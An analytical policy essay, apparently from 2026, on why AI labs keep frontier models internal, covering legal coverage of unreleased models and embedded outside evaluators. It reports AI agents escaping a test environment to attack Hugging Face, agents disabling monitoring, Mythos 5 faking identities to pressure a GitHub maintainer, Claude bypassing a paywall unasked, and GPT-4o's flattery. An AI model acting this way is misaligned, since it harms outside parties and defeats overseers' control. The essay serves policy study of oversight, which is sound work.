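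Revenue is the plainest reason for labs to release their models. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the company could be ready to list its shares in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that by late October Anthropic had filed the registration document for its own listing. It had gone public by the time Mills's report appeared. Investors who have just bought shares expect sales to grow, and a lab would struggle to explain why its best product was unavailable. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, the opposite of what one would expect if the labs were eager to keep models internal.

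Competition also pushes labs to release their models. In the autumn, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 points on Epoch's index, Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. With models this close, a lab that skips a release may quickly lose customers to a competitor.

But competition only forces a lab to release enough to stay ahead. On Anthropic's index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November, 3 points below Fable 5.2. Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones, so the true lead may be smaller. If the lead is real, Anthropic can keep its 186.3-point model internal without giving up first place. A lab in second place has less freedom to withhold models, so withholding should be most common at the leading lab.

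### Withholding products from Europe

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not offer its next multimodal Llama model, which could work with images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". That is almost exactly the reason a company would have to give to support the claim about secrecy.

Meta's complaint was about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act. Meta had planned to train its AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts but paused the plan in June 2024 after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to. It still intended to offer the new model in the United Kingdom. British privacy law is nearly identical to the GDPR, but Meta said it did not face the same uncertainty there.

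That comparison rules out most other explanations. The model was as dangerous, expensive and easy to copy in London as in Paris. The text of the law was also much the same, so stricter wording can't easily explain the difference. The remaining explanation is how Meta expected regulators to apply the law.

Meta followed through when it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024. The licence barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using the image models, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. The text-only models had no such restriction. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same exclusion, which covered the main models because they all handled images. Meta's chatbot did reach the EU in March 2025, at first with text features only.

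Apple similarly said in June 2024 that it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of uncertainty over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The delay matched the law's scope quite closely, since the law covered Apple's phone software but not its Mac software. European Mac owners could use the features from October 2024, while iPhone owners had to wait until the following spring.

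Both companies had a motive to exaggerate their fear of EU regulators. They were campaigning against the way the EU regulated them, and withholding a product puts pressure on officials. In September 2024 Meta helped to organise an open letter calling for more consistent European decisions on AI. American labs, by contrast, have reason to hide their fear of officials at home.

These cases show that unpredictable regulation can keep a finished AI product from some customers. But Meta released the models to most of the world, so the cases don't show a retreat into internal deployment. Researchers outside the EU could download and examine the weights, so people outside Meta as a whole lost little access.

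Meta could leave out one region and keep the rest of its market, but an American lab has no equivalent way to avoid its own government. The June directive led Anthropic to switch its models off for everyone. A lab that feared another such order could protect itself only by giving up nearly all its customers. That is far more business than Meta gave up, which is one reason to expect less withholding.

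### What data would separate the explanations?

Each explanation predicts that different circumstances will lengthen a delay.

| Explanation | What should lengthen the delay | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable enforcement | A surprising penalty against any lab for a release | Legal advice and board papers from before and after the penalty |
| Misuse | High scores on tests of cyber or biological skills | Dated test results for unreleased models |
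| Poor control of the model | Deception or rule-breaking in internal tests | Outside evaluators' findings before each release decision |
| Serving cost | Expensive answers or a shortage of chips | Cost per task and spare computing power at the time |
| Copying by rivals | Signs that rivals quickly match released models | Records of large-scale querying by competitors |
| Research advantage | Skill at AI research, even in a harmless model | The share of research that the model performs |

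Fear of enforcement and fear of misuse are the hardest reasons to tell apart. The June directive concerned cyber abilities, so a lab that feared another directive would hold back the same models as a lab that feared cyberattacks. Timing could help distinguish them, because punishing a rival might make a lab more afraid of enforcement without changing its own model's cyber abilities.

With staff-access and public-release dates for enough models, researchers could compare labs as Moehlecke compared challenged and unchallenged tobacco policies. Suppose the average wait between the two dates rose from 12 to 18 weeks at American labs after a surprising penalty, and from 8 to 10 weeks at labs beyond the American government's reach. Researchers would attribute the extra 4 weeks to something specific to the American labs. That might be their lead in automating research rather than the penalty, so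 researchers would also want to check whether the wait shortened once the government published clear rules.

Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a lab may not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. This could provide another test of why labs hold models back, because keeping a model private would help a lab's research much less during that period. If labs then released models sooner, they had probably been holding them back for the research advantage. If they still waited, safety, cost or fear of penalties would be a more likely reason.

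The labs have begun to publish some of the necessary figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first and third measures are relevant to research advantage and cost. But according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned METR check of how it split computing power between safety and capabilities. None of the three measures records when staff first used a model or why the company delayed its release.

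## Does the law reach models that are never released?

Laws in California, New York and the European Union cover at least some models that only a lab's own staff use. In 2026 American officials also acted against Anthropic and OpenAI over their internal models. Keeping a model internal therefore doesn't exempt a lab from the law, but it does make the lab harder to catch, because regulators mostly learn about an internal model from the lab itself or from someone the model has harmed.

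Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the main laws and bills of 2025 section by section.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A lab therefore owes the public a transparency report only when it releases a model. But large developers have other duties that apply to internal use. They must:

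- publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight;
- review those assessments when they decide to release a model or "use it extensively internally";
- send the state a confidential summary of the risks of internal use every quarter;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and note whether internal use was involved.

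The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't depend on release either. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it covers a foreseeable risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes nearly the same duties as California's law but gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, so officials at least know which companies to watch. But it lacks California's protections for whistleblowers, and it covers only models that a lab develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

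Neither law defines "extensive" use. A lab could let fifty researchers use a new model every day and decide that this was still development. A model can also do harm before anyone uses it extensively. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026 were taking part in a test.

### What triggers the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, which are products built around models, such as coding assistants. A system comes under the Act when its maker sells it or puts it into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying it "for own use" in the EU. The duties on models start only with "placing on the market", which, read alone, would exclude a model that its developer never releases.

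Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most internal models anyway, though indirectly. Staff rarely use a model on its own. The lab connects it to tools, code and servers, which makes it part of a system, and then puts that system into service for its own use. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market.

However, the same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A lab could argue that its AI research assistant falls under this exception. The European Commission could reply that the assistant is essential to the lab's next product. An American lab might also avoid the Act by keeping the model away from its European offices, since the Act covers a lab's own use of a model only if that use is in the EU.

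The research exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research, such as a model that a lab trains to misbehave to study the misbehaviour. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up work on the next commercial model shouldn't qualify, but the exemption's boundaries are untested.

Labs that sign the Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They have to send the Commission a detailed report on the model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. Before then, the Commission mainly sees a high-level description of the lab's safety procedures. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Code does not bind companies or courts, although the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories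 follow it.

Stix and colleagues were more hopeful about existing legal language. In 2025 they examined more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU legal texts, and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. Courts might therefore apply many of these texts to internal models without new legislation. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which became law after that review, both define deployment as giving a third party access, and cover internal use only through separate clauses. Ambiguous wording also makes enforcement less predictable, because a lab might learn only in court that its internal use counted as deployment.

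### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments recur in American state bills and foreign rules, so a federal law would probably include them. It is less certain that these requirements would apply before release.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Kwon and Casper think this duty arguably covers a very large model built only for internal research. But the bill enforces the duty by forbidding non-compliant deployment, which it defines as letting a model out of the developer's custody. A lab that ignored the duty and never released its model would break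 the law, but the ban wouldn't affect it. The bill could create the incentive for secrecy that critics of the June directive fear.

A bipartisan House draft bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If this ban covered the duties on internal use in California and New York, it would suspend the most explicit American rules on unreleased models. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thinks the draft does too little about advanced AI.

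Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law must override state laws because differing state laws are costly and confusing. A single law would be easier for labs to predict. But it would reduce the advantage of secrecy only if it covered internal use at least as well as the state laws it replaced.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two more proposals that Democrats put forward in October. A House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and Senator Maria Cantwell's framework addresses catastrophic risks. Democrats take control of Congress in January, when any bill the present Congress hasn't passed will lapse. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, expects the Trump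 administration to veto whatever Democrats pass.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper call the uncertainty about which internal uses count "scope ambiguity". It is one of three gaps they find in all four sets of rules.

The rules also require checks at fixed points, while an internal model can change every day. Suppose a lab assesses a model in January, trains it on the company's own code in February and lets it start training runs in March. Each change may look minor, but by March the model can do far more than it could when the lab assessed it. Customers need stable versions of a public model, which give its maker natural occasions to reassess it, but staff can manage without stable versions. California's quarterly summaries and the EU's reviews after a "material" change both help, but the lab largely decides which changes are important enough to report.

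The remaining gap is in what officials can learn about unreleased models. Released models attract user reports, research and press coverage whether or not the lab cooperates. With an internal model, officials may lack the power to demand information until they establish that the law covers it, and they may need that same information to establish coverage. Any information they do receive is hard to verify because both state laws require summaries instead of the underlying test data.

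| Law or bill | What officials receive without asking | What a lab avoids by not releasing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Quarterly summaries and incident reports | The public transparency report |
| RAISE Act | Registration, quarterly summaries and incident reports | The public transparency report |
| EU AI Act and Code | A general safety framework and serious incident reports | The detailed model report |
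| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nothing about a purely internal model | The ban on non-compliant deployment |

### Enforcement that reached inside

According to Anthropic, the June directive's ban on foreign nationals covered the company's own foreign employees from the start. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so an export order can affect a research office in San Francisco as well as a customer abroad. A lab with many foreign researchers may find it simpler to stop using the model than to separate its staff by nationality.

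But the order covered only two of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 to its own staff, Amazon's researchers couldn't have tested it, and officials would probably have had no fault to act on. An order that covers employees may even make a lab more secretive, because releasing a model then puts the lab's own use of it at risk too.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives labs a reason to worry about models they haven't released. In July 2026, about 700 agents running experimental OpenAI models left what should have been an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of building safeguards into its public models but deliberately omitting or removing them during experiments,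 and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

Bonta is suing under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which don't depend on whether OpenAI had deployed a model. He wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each agent as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $3.5 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which could cost it much more.

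OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a complaint about unequal enforcement, similar to Anthropic's in June. Nuisance law also has no published standard for how secure an AI test must be, but a careful company could have foreseen trouble if its agents broke into someone else's computers.

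The case also shows how much officials can miss. OpenAI said it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had published only 27. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report that internal agents had disabled monitoring, and accuses the company of misleading the public about safety. Other labs might conclude that they should promise and publish less.

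ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that four nonprofit groups had asked a San Francisco court on 12 November to stop five companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, from developing or deploying new models. If the groups won, keeping a model internal would not protect a lab. They too rely on California's unfair competition law. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property, and the groups say the companies' models have forced them to divert resources from other work. Courts seldom stop a whole industry's research, so labs probably don't expect to lose, and the suit is unlikely to change many release decisions soon.

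### How much protection does secrecy still give?

A penalty deters a lab only if the lab expects someone to discover the failure. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of causing an incident that would cost its maker 100 in penalties. Outsiders would discover 90% of incidents after a release, but only 30% of those in internal use. The expected penalty is

0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18 for release, and

0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 for internal use.

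If release is worth 100 and internal use 90, the lab gets 82 by releasing the model and 84 by keeping it internal, so it doesn't release it. If compulsory reports doubled the share of internal incidents that officials discovered, the lab would get only 78 from internal use and would release the model, even with no increase in the penalty. If weak safeguards doubled the chance of an internal incident to 40%, the lab would also get 78 from internal use, even without the reports.

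These numbers are only illustrative, but the actions of 2026 probably changed the comparison in this direction. OpenAI's rivals now know that an internal test can lead to a state lawsuit, and that this one came to light because the agents attacked another company. A lab whose models misbehave only on its own computers has much less reason to expect a case.

Extending the law to unreleased models wouldn't make enforcement more predictable. If officials could ban internal models as suddenly as they banned Fable 5, labs would gain less from secrecy, but they might also train fewer models or move their research abroad.

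### Duties that begin before release

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does instead of whether its maker calls the work research. The rules could apply, for example, once a company relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. But officials would largely have to trust the lab's description of what the model does. A limit on the total computing power a model uses in operation would be easier to verify, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

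Anthropic's proposal to Congress in June would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). The proposal listed AI-accelerated AI development as a catastrophic risk, which suggests some concern with what happens before release.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since outlined principles for a broader law. According to Stanton, he wants labs to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or deploy one internally. The government could block internal use as well as release, but only through a defined procedure, "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This would address the secrecy and the unpredictability if officials followed the procedure in a crisis.

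People disagree about how much danger should justify a ban. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A high, published threshold would make bans rarer and easier to foresee. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

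Early duties could also burden ordinary research and expose trade secrets. Kwon and Casper reply that banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already give regulators confidential information. One penalty they mention, forbidding a lab to release models until it shows that its internal use complies with the law, could backfire. A lab that valued its model mainly for research would lose little from the ban. Fines based on revenue, or personal liability for executives who misdescribe internal models, would be harder to ignore.

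### Should release come before research?

Another approach is to make an unreleased model less useful to its maker. Under Patel's rule, a model would have to spend 90 days in public use before it could help build its successor. The lab in the earlier example values release at 100 and internal use at 60. If 50 of that 60 comes from building the next model, the rule cuts the value of an unreleased model to 10. The lab would then accept up to 90 in extra expected penalties to release the model, instead of 40.

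Patel argues that a lab has to solve every problem of public release anyway before it can trust a model to build its successor. In Patel's view, a lab can't rely on monitors to catch agents sabotaging the next model if those monitors can't catch a customer making a weapon. This goes a little too far, because an obedient model might be safe with vetted researchers and dangerous with one customer who wanted a bioweapon. Patel does allow labs time to build safeguards, and suggests that public versions could refuse to do AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use them for it.

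He would also have let Anthropic use Mythos for research once Fable was public. Outsiders would then have tested only the restricted version, and a lab could try to satisfy the rule with a version so limited or expensive that few people used it.

Patel's rule would also make a sudden ban hurt a lab more. If officials suspended a model during its 90 days, the lab would lose sales and have to postpone using the model to build the next one. Whoever controlled releases would have considerable control over the pace of AI research, so the rule would work better alongside clear limits on the government's power to ban a model.

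Brinton would let labs use only publicly released models for any internal research and development. This rule covers more work than Patel's but has no 90-day wait. Brinton thinks it would preserve the labs' revenue and America's lead over China, but concedes that it wouldn't slow AI enough on its own. Labs have to test a model before they release it, so the rule would need an exception for safety work. Officials would then have to decide which research counts as safety work.

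Amodei's proposed waiting period is milder, because a lab could keep its model private for 60 to 90 days and then use it to improve the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate.

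*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested waiting periods in a forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. A waiting period might still discourage secrecy, but 14 days is probably too short, because safeguards for a public release can take longer than that to build.

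### Liability and safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from penalties or lawsuits if it has met a published standard. It would address unpredictable enforcement directly, because a lab that met the standard would know it could release its model. The 1998 law that protected suppliers of implant materials worked roughly this way. The EU's Code offers weaker protection, because signatories can expect "increased trust" from the Commission but no immunity.

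In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that companies that comply with AI regulation should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees. AI changes quickly, so a lab may discover a danger that the published standard omits. If compliance gave the lab full immunity, it would have less reason to act on what it knew, and the people it harmed would bear the loss.

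A safe harbour could give labs some protection without that drawback if it covered only government bans and fines and left injured people free to sue. The June directive was a government ban, and nobody had shown that Fable 5 had injured anyone. Officials would still need a way to act on new evidence, perhaps by suspending a model for a short fixed period while they published their reasons and heard the lab's reply. The standard would also have to cover internal use, or a lab could avoid it by never releasing the model.

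## How much outside scrutiny is lost when a model is not released?

Keeping a model internal reduces outside scrutiny because the lab chooses who sees it, whereas anyone with an account can test a public model. But even a public release reveals little about what the lab did with the model beforehand, and a few invited assessors have begun to report on that.

### What release makes possible

The users of a public model are independent of its maker and use it in ways the maker didn't plan for. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI's own measurements before the launch had looked good.

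Outsiders also red-team public models, which means they deliberately try to make them misbehave. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic invited security researchers to report ways around its cyber safeguards through HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws. Academics can compare many public models at once. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who used public models' scores to forecast what later models would be able to do.

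When labs release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities and test results. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic estimated in the card for Opus 5.5 that its progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times. Journalists depend less on release because they also have sources inside the labs. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

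| Kind of scrutiny | Example | Does it survive private deployment? | Does it survive internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent benchmarks | Epoch AI's score of 164 for Fable 5.1 | Only if the lab gives a tester access | Only if the lab gives a tester access |
| Academic study | Forecasts based on public models' scores | Rarely | Only by invitation |
| Red-teaming by strangers | HackerOne reports on Fable 5 | No, but partners can do it | No, but invited testers can do it |
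| User reports | Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery | From partners | From staff |
| Press attention | The report on OpenAI's ignored warnings | Yes | Yes, but mostly through leaks |
| System card | The Opus 5.5 card | Often, and some laws may require a report | Only if the lab chooses |

Private deployment preserves some of the most skilled scrutiny. Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass in Fable 5, is also a partner in Project Glasswing, so those researchers might have found a similar fault in a privately deployed model. But partners can report faults only to the lab, and they may want to stay on good terms with it.

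*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay, guesses that giving a model only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of release. This guess seems too pessimistic about finding software flaws, since more than 100 expert organisations can find many of them. It is more plausible about public understanding, because a teacher or a local official learns little from a model that only security companies can use.

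### Was scrutiny at release ever enough?

In a January 2025 essay, METR argued that testing a model just before release comes too late for some dangers. Crash tests make sense for cars because cars mostly endanger people after they are sold, but an AI model can endanger the public while it is still in the lab. Thieves can steal it as soon as it exists, and employees can misuse it in secret. The model itself might pursue goals its makers didn't intend, sabotage their research or copy itself to computers they don't control.

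Theft is also harder to undo than the other dangers. A lab can stop staff or customers from using a model, but thieves can still steal its weights for as long as the lab stores them.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this argument. Outside testers have usually received the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testers could not have caught the attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that risk depends partly on a lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Customers can't inspect those procedures. Apollo had an interest in its conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but the timing of the attack is strong evidence for it.

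METR did not want a few invited testers to replace public scrutiny. It recommended that labs test models before staff use them widely, improve security and monitoring, protect whistleblowers, and disclose how they handle dangerous capabilities even in unreleased models.

*Beware delaying public deployment* also starts from the danger of internal use, but focuses on the gap between internal use and public release. It argues that an AI used to build its successor largely determines the successor's goals, so if the first AI has bad goals, checking the successor before release is probably too late. Delaying the first AI's release therefore doesn't prevent the most dangerous step, which is using it to build the successor, and it gives the public, other researchers and most officials less time to understand what is coming.

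The essay illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI rapidly improving itself. The public has models that are months behind, which contributes to a lack of effective action. But a scenario can't show that earlier release would have led to better decisions, and officials may ignore a danger even when everyone can see it.

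The essay concedes that release has costs:

- Criminals could use a capable model in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and a delay gives defenders a head start.
- Rivals could use the model to speed up their own research or train their models on its answers. The essay considers this possibly the biggest drawback.
- Delaying release might be a politically useful first step towards slowing development itself.

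Its author thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh these costs but is "far from confident", and recommends that labs not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. This essay is compatible with METR's because a lab could accept stricter oversight of internal use and still release its models promptly.

### Who can examine an unreleased model?

Government testers already see some models before release. In June, Anthropic promised officials early access, which it described as a chance to test models "before broad release". It is unclear from that wording whether the promise covers a model the company never intends to release.

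Government testers can find serious problems in a privately deployed model. Bot Mutiny reports that, in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer on the code-sharing site GitHub into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic disclosed the episode, but labs have less reason to publicise findings that could embarrass them or help a competitor.

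**METR at Anthropic.** On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

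METR had less formal freedom under its earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but it removed most of the key evidence from the acceleration assessment two weeks later, for which METR had much deeper access. The earlier review probably contained fewer commercial secrets because it relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. A lab may want to redact more when an assessor has deeper access.

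On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The assignments are narrower and shorter than ordinary jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months checking training, testing and internal deployment for signs that models undermine the controls on them or on their successors. The team may also explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work, so readers can judge whether a lack of findings could be due to an incomplete investigation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation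 and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's new safety programme much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organisations credible but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

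An earlier exercise shows the value and limits of a short visit. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected production systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

**The White House accord.** On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

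1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers training, so a company can't avoid its commitments by withholding a model. But it creates no legal requirements, and the auditors report to the board, so the public may learn nothing. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. According to Basu, Amodei described it as only "a start". OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its assessment programme, so it may have had some effect, but Amodei and Altman had both promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the accord.

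Labs sometimes report incidents that outsiders would have struggled to discover. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models left test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall without being asked to, in order to obtain vote totals from the state of Georgia for an internal statistics project. But a lab can report only what it notices, and it may not publish all of that. California alleges that OpenAI published only about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators.

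The channels compare as follows:

| Channel | Breadth | Independence | Right to publish | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Very many people, who see only the finished product | High | Broad | None over the lab |
| Government testing | Few testers, mostly concerned with security | Independent of the lab, but open to political pressure | Officials decide | Mostly voluntary in the US |
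| METR at Anthropic | Six people with deep access | No pay, but Anthropic controls access | No veto, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| OpenAI's assessors | Four organisations on agreed subjects | Separate organisations, but OpenAI agrees the scope | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | Agreements with OpenAI |
| White House accord | Controls at six companies | Requires an independent auditor | Reports go to a board committee | None |
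| Labs' disclosures | Whatever the lab notices | None | The lab decides | Some laws require incident reports |

### What did METR learn at Anthropic?

METR's November assessment is the best available test of what invited assessors can learn about unreleased work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and internal AI use, according to Bot Mutiny.

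METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The evidence is therefore stronger for some acceleration than for a doubling.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR found no bottleneck holding back further progress. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, but Anthropic's researchers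 saw signs that it might soon.

Outsiders could have missed much of this even if they had tested every public model thoroughly. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Including recent internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. This supports the worry in *Beware delaying public deployment* that a wide release gap misleads the public. It also shows that an assessor can correct the public's understanding without the lab releasing the models.

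METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In a confidential version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate only slightly under 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public version was consistent with a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.9, which have quite different implications.

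In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Customers could not have made that judgement by testing Fable 5.

The redactions kept readers from checking much of the reasoning. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public therefore knows that METR saw no bottleneck but can't examine why, even though the question of whether progress will keep accelerating depends heavily on that finding.

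Some redactions were probably reasonable, since a rival could use the details of Anthropic's training methods. But Anthropic decided what to remove, and it had an interest in how the report made it look. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

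Invited assessors also see only what the lab agrees to show them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it dropped the planned check on its use of computing power before METR reached a conclusion.

### Can a few assessors replace many outsiders?

Each group is likely to find different faults. Suppose that n people look for a fault independently and each has a probability p of finding it. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

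1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 5,000 customers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a fault, the probability that at least one of them finds it is above 99%. If six assessors each have a 20% chance, the probability is about 74%, but it falls towards 20% if they use the same methods and overlook the same things. If the fault appears only in the lab's internal records, customers have no chance of finding it, however many there are.

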